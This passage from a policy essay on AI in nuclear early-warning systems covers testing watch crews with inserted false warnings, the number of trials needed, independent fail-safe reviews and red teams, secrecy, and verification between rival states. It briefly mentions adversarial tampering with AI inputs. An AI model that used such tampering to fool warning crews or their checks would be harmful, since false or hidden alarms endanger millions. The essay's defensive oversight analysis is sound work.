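The clauses don't guarantee the right answer. If cloud had also blocked the second satellite's view, its failure to detect an attack would have meant little, and an officer in a hurry might have dismissed a real one.

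### Where the clauses conflict

Independence and accuracy conflict most when the separate channel contradicts the combined picture. If the combined picture always prevails, the separate channel has no effect. The drafter could instead cap confidence at "medium" until the two agree or staff establish that one has failed. An enemy could exploit the cap by jamming one channel, but the cap would not delay the president, because in Blair's timeline a medium-confidence report is enough to bring the president onto the call. The cap would only prevent the briefing from reporting high confidence while the evidence conflicted.

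Together, the clauses also divide an officer's attention. Within about three minutes, the officer might have to read an AI mark, a source count, two error rates and a second channel, then record an observation. Hays argues for designing such systems around the quality of a decision rather than its speed, but too many labels would harm both. A drafter could limit the main screen to whatever contradicts the alarm, along with any "untested" or AI mark, and let the officer reach the rest in one step. Even that might be too much to read, which only trials with tired crews would show.

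The hardest conflict is between allowing time for dissent and protecting forces that could be lost during the delay. With the shortest warnings, the existing steps already take longer than the missile's flight, so there is no time for dissent before the silo-based missiles are at risk, however the requirement is worded. Waiving the requirement for short warnings would remove the check when commanders have the least time to discover a false alarm.

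The alternative is to refuse the waiver, accept that the missiles in silos might be lost, and rely on the submarines to retaliate. That is a choice about launch policy, and the officials who write rules for warning software rarely have the power to make it. They can at least force the people who do to choose openly by adding one sentence to the requirement. It would bar anyone from recommending a launch before warheads land unless staff have consulted the separate channel, opened the sensor data and heard the case against the warning.

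## How to check that the requirement is met

The most direct way to find out whether a government's watch officers would catch a false warning is to give them some false warnings and count how many they catch. An inspector could confirm that the government has adopted all eleven clauses and still not know whether its officers would catch one.

### An exercise with known errors

Testers from outside the command would record sensor data from ordinary nights and then alter some of it. Officers would work through the altered data in a simulator that has the same screens and software as the real warning centre, but no outgoing line to the nuclear forces. They would know that some shifts contain errors, but not which shifts, how many errors or what kind. The testers could insert, for example:

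- glare on clouds that the software reports as five missiles with high confidence
- a real missile track that the software marks as harmless
- an intelligence summary that presents one intercepted message as several sources
- a broken radar that the fault detector reports as healthy
- a separate warning channel that has stopped updating

Some shifts must also contain a realistic attack, because otherwise a crew that rejected every warning would get a perfect score.

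For each error, the testers would record whether the crew caught it, how long dissent took and which evidence the officers opened. They should note both when an officer first voices a doubt and when that doubt reaches the person making the assessment. In Blair's timeline the warning teams have three minutes, so a doubt that arrives after that is too late for the first assessment. The evidence record should come from the screen logs, since people in earlier experiments remembered signs that had never appeared. Testers can also use this record to tell whether officers rejected a warning because they had checked it or because they reject nearly everything.

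The Federation of American Scientists would add simulated attacks on the AI itself, such as tampered inputs, to see how the software and its operators respond.

Testers can't tell from a high approval rate alone whether officers are catching errors. Suppose officers review 1,000 outputs, ten of them wrong, and approve 990. They may have rejected the ten wrong outputs, or they may have approved all ten and rejected ten correct ones. The approval rate is 99% in both cases. Testers can distinguish the two cases by inserting errors themselves, because they then know which outputs they altered.

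### How many trials are enough

If a crew approves a fraction *p* of false warnings, its chance of catching all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the crew does catch them all, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 20 trials, that limit is close to 3/*n*, so it takes about 60 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. After ten trials without a failure, the crew could still be approving as many as 26% of false warnings.

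Each failure increases the number of trials needed.

| False warnings the crew approved | Trials needed to show a rate below 5% | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The testers have to fix the number of trials in advance. If they could stop whenever the results looked good, the limits in the table would no longer hold.

With one inserted error per crew each month, a single crew would need five years to complete 60 trials and 25 years to complete 300. By then its members would have left and engineers would have replaced the software. Four command centres with five crews each could complete 60 trials in three months and 300 in fifteen. But pooled results measure the crews' average performance and can hide a weak crew. In a pool of 60 trials, each crew faces only three errors, and a crew that approves a third of all false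 warnings has a 30% chance of catching all three.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers reuse one scenario, or crews describe it to each other, 60 trials provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1 between results, the formula for related reports gives the equivalent of about nine independent trials, and nine trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 28%. Even a large and varied test covers only the kinds of error that its designers thought of. For example, nobody designing a test in 1960 would have included the radar echoes from the moon that caused a false missile warning that year.

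To learn whether AI helps catch errors, testers would have to repeat the test with the same errors and the AI switched off. Reliably distinguishing a 90% catch rate from an 80% one takes about 200 errors with the AI and 200 without it, so a command that ran only a few exercises a year could not tell whether the AI helped.

### Crews who know they are being tested

Officers in a simulator know that nothing on the screen can start a war and that some of the warnings are false, which makes it easier for them to doubt the software. A failed exercise is therefore more informative than a passed one, because a crew that approves false warnings while looking for them will probably also approve them during a normal shift.

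Inspectors can estimate how much the setting affects officers' behavior by comparing logs from the simulator with logs from ordinary watches. If officers open the sensor data for 95% of alarms in the simulator but for only 20% on ordinary watches, their exercise results are weak evidence of how they normally work.

Secretly inserting errors into the live system would avoid this problem. Airport security services do something similar, using software to add pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Inserting a false missile attack is much more dangerous. In November 1979, fighters took off after test data appeared on live displays. A rival might also see the alert and react to it.

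Testers could limit secret inserts to routine tracks that staff handle at the first desk. Software would have to remove each insert before any report left the room, and one person at every command post would need to know about it and be able to stop the test. Testers should not use secret inserts during a crisis. Officers who know about secret tests might also mistake a real attack for one. If testers followed a firm rule never to insert an attack into the live system, officers would know that any attack warning there was either real or a fault. Simulated attacks would then have to run only in the simulator, despite its limits.

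Presidents are harder to test than crews. The Cipher Brief reports that, with one exception, presidents since Nixon have refused invitations to take part in strategic nuclear exercises. An exercise with a stand-in can show whether the briefing conveys doubt clearly, but not how a particular president would react.

### Who could do the checking

The broadest existing check is a *nuclear fail-safe review*, an independent examination of how an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised act could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. The United States completed one in 1992, under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits it with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the reviewers heard from experts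 outside government, took dissenting views into account and used *red teams*, which are groups assigned to attack a plan or system to find its weaknesses. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington.)

Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* lists early-warning and attack assessment systems among the review's subjects, and false warning of an attack among the dangers the review was meant to reduce. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but it doesn't describe any findings. Any conclusions the reviewers reached about AI came before STRATCOM called it "integral" to its mission and before DIU asked companies for software to combine missile-warning data.

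In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of NTI called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct new fail-safe reviews that cover AI. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), she argues that earlier reviewers may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that testers can adequately validate them. She also notes that the people building the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert. Reviews would also have to happen much more often, because a model can change in an afternoon and three decades passed between the first two American reviews.

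Although legislators can't run the tests themselves, they can make funding depend on the results. In a recent defence act, Congress limited some Air Force funds until the service submitted a plan for acquiring its airborne command post, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Congress could hold back part of the budget for warning software until it received the results of an exercise with inserted errors. Congress would have to specify the number and kinds of error, because otherwise a few easy trials might satisfy the condition.

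Inspectors general, who audit government departments from within, are better suited to checking records. They could confirm that the exercises took place, that nobody edited the logs and that no officer suffered for dissenting in good faith. Few of them could judge whether a model's training data were suitable, and a president can dismiss them.

The closest precedent for that technical work is the annual assessment of American nuclear warheads. The U.S. Code requires each weapons laboratory to have a red team, including experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the laboratory's conclusions. The team reports to the head of that same laboratory. In its report to the U.S. Congress, a 1990 panel on nuclear weapons safety proposed a stronger arrangement in which red teams could take unresolved disputes to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. A team testing warning software should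 be able to do the same, because STRATCOM has an interest in its own software passing.

The Federation of American Scientists' risk framework is weaker on this point. It would have STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office lead the assessments together. Including STRATCOM makes sense because it knows the operations, but it would then be helping to assess itself. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found that people inside and outside the Pentagon saw a need for analyses of nuclear war risk done outside it.

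Reviewers also need to talk to crews, because a log can't show why an officer kept quiet. For an independent Department of Defense review (2014), a team visited all Navy and Air Force nuclear forces in the United States and three nuclear sites in Europe to listen to the people who did the work. A similar team could ask watch officers in private whether they feel free to reject the software's output.

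### What secrecy prevents

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of the false inputs that fooled a crew would show an enemy how to fool it again. But it also prevents outsiders from repeating a test, comparing results from different years or finding out whether anyone fixed a fault.

Much of the 1992 review is still classified. NTI found good evidence that the Pentagon followed the review's advice to put coded locks on submarine-based missiles, finishing in 1996 or 1997. It found little public information about what happened to the review's recommendations on command, control and communications. Later, a classified assessment of these systems worried members of Congress. When Breaking Defense asked about it, STRATCOM said it could not comment and several other people declined to speak. Legislators with clearance could act on the assessment, but voters and researchers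 could not judge whether those legislators had done enough.

A government could safely publish more than it does. Each year, it could state how many errors the testers inserted, who chose them, and whether the crews met a standard set beforehand, without describing any scenario. If it promised before the exercise to publish the results, it would find it harder to release only the good ones. Readers would still have to trust that the errors were realistic, which only a security-cleared team independent of the command could confirm.

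### Checks between states

A state will find it much harder to check a rival's compliance than its own. Satellites can count missile silos, and Kimball argues that states could verify a freeze on launchers remotely, but satellites can't show which software a command centre is running or whether an officer opened the sensor data before approving a warning.

Inspections wouldn't solve this, because a state could show inspectors one version of a program and install another after they left. It would also have good reason to keep inspectors out, since anyone who learned which signals the software rejects would know how to hide an attack from it. Even counting missiles has become harder to arrange. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

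**Published doctrine** is the easiest measure to adopt. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools in their command systems and on their safeguards. A state could lie in such a report, but outsiders could check it against budgets, contracts and officials' speeches in countries that publish them. Reports would be more useful if states used the same terms. The 1992 review suggested a shared American and Russian lexicon for command and control, and China's narrower definition of the subject makes that idea more useful now.

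States might also agree on testing methods without sharing their results. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that some AI standards and testing practices are already public because the technology comes largely from private companies. An agreement could refer to those more easily than to secret military programmes. For example, two rivals could each promise to insert at least 60 errors a year in their tests. Neither could check that the other had kept its promise, but officials in each country would have a specific commitment to meet.

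**Launch notifications** are different because a rival can check them. If a state announces a missile test, its rival can use satellites and radars to see whether the launch matches the announcement. A record of accurate notices would give officers a reason to believe the next one. But notices help only if they reach the warning crews, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not.

Hotlines let leaders ask about an alarm, but a denial is weak evidence that the alarm is false. A government would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Details that the other side can check are stronger evidence, such as a rocket's launch site, path and expected landing time. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to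 set up a new AI safety* (2026). In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the AI arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals.

### The warning centre that never opened

**Shared warning data** would go further by letting each side see some of what the other's sensors detect. The United States and Russia tried this because of the Year 2000 computer problem. In 1999 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, John Hamre, told Congress that Russian warning screens "could go blank" when the date changed (Nextgov, *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center*, 1999). The two countries ran a temporary joint centre over the new year so that Russian officers would have American launch data if their own systems failed.

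In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to make the arrangement permanent with a centre near Moscow. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, gives one reason as the need "to minimize the consequences of a false missile attack warning". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the centre would also have stored advance notices of missile and space launches. That December, the two foreign ministers signed a more detailed memorandum on how the notices would work.

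The U.S.-Russian warning centre never opened. STRATCOM's commander explained in Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* that the unresolved issues included who would pay and who would be liable. These are ordinary problems for a construction project, and that they could block the centre suggests neither government gave it much priority after the Year 2000 deadline passed.

The design also had a weakness, because in a crisis Russian officers would have had to trust data from the country they suspected of attacking them. The Cato Institute argued during George W. Bush's presidency that the United States should instead help Russia obtain reliable warning satellites of its own. Officers can trust their own country's sensors even when relations are at their worst, so this would have been the better safeguard against a false alarm. But helping a rival detect an attack is politically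 difficult, and better warning can also make the rival more willing to plan for launch on warning.

If each side sent any new centre only its AI model's assessment, the other side couldn't check it. The agreement would also have to cover the sensor detections behind the assessment, which reveal more about the satellites. Each country would have to keep the shared data separate from its own until staff had compared the two. Otherwise, a false report from the centre could get into its own data and appear to confirm itself.

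### Talks among the nuclear powers

The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Two days earlier, Höller had described the prospects for weapons cuts as low in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (2026). NTI set a more modest standard in *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026). It said that a commitment from the leaders and clear instructions to begin expert talks would be a significant outcome, since progress depends on sustained work by diplomats and military specialists. The promise meets part of that standard, but it does not commit anyone to discuss AI in warning systems.

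Such talks could at least turn the pledges into specific duties, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) recommends. One objection is that AI changes too fast for diplomats to keep up. Perry World House replies that the pace that matters is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, which takes years. That is plausible for the core warning system, which has old hardware and long approvals, but not for an analyst who can start using a chatbot right away.

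### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worthless

Sceptics can fairly object that a pledge nobody can verify is not evidence of what a rival is doing, and so gives other states no reason to relax. A state might announce human checks, remove them to save time and never be caught. A government that believed the pledge might even become less careful.

But a state that cheats on a missile limit gains missiles, whereas one that drops its checks on false alarms mainly endangers itself. Andreasen argues that every nuclear-armed state benefits from its own safeguards and from other states'. In February 2026, former officials and experts from many countries took the same position in the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*, calling for stronger national safeguards that would need no "negotiation, treaty, or verification". The signatories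 included a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former head of Pakistan's army and two Chinese experts, though none of them spoke for a government.

A country can reduce the combined risk through its own safeguards, even if it can't verify its rival's. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals each have a 1% chance per year of launching because of a false warning. The combined risk is about 2%. If one halves its own risk, the total falls to about 1.5%, even if the other does nothing. The coded locks on American submarines, for example, did not depend on inspecting Russia's.

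A state has good reason to adopt some safeguards alone. A separate warning channel, labels on AI-written reports and exercises with inserted errors cost money but delay nothing in an emergency. The argument for acting alone is weaker when a safeguard takes time, such as hearing a dissenting officer or comparing two sensors, because a government that thinks its rival has automated those steps may feel pressure to do the same. The lack of verification does real harm here, since neither side can prove that it has kept its checks.
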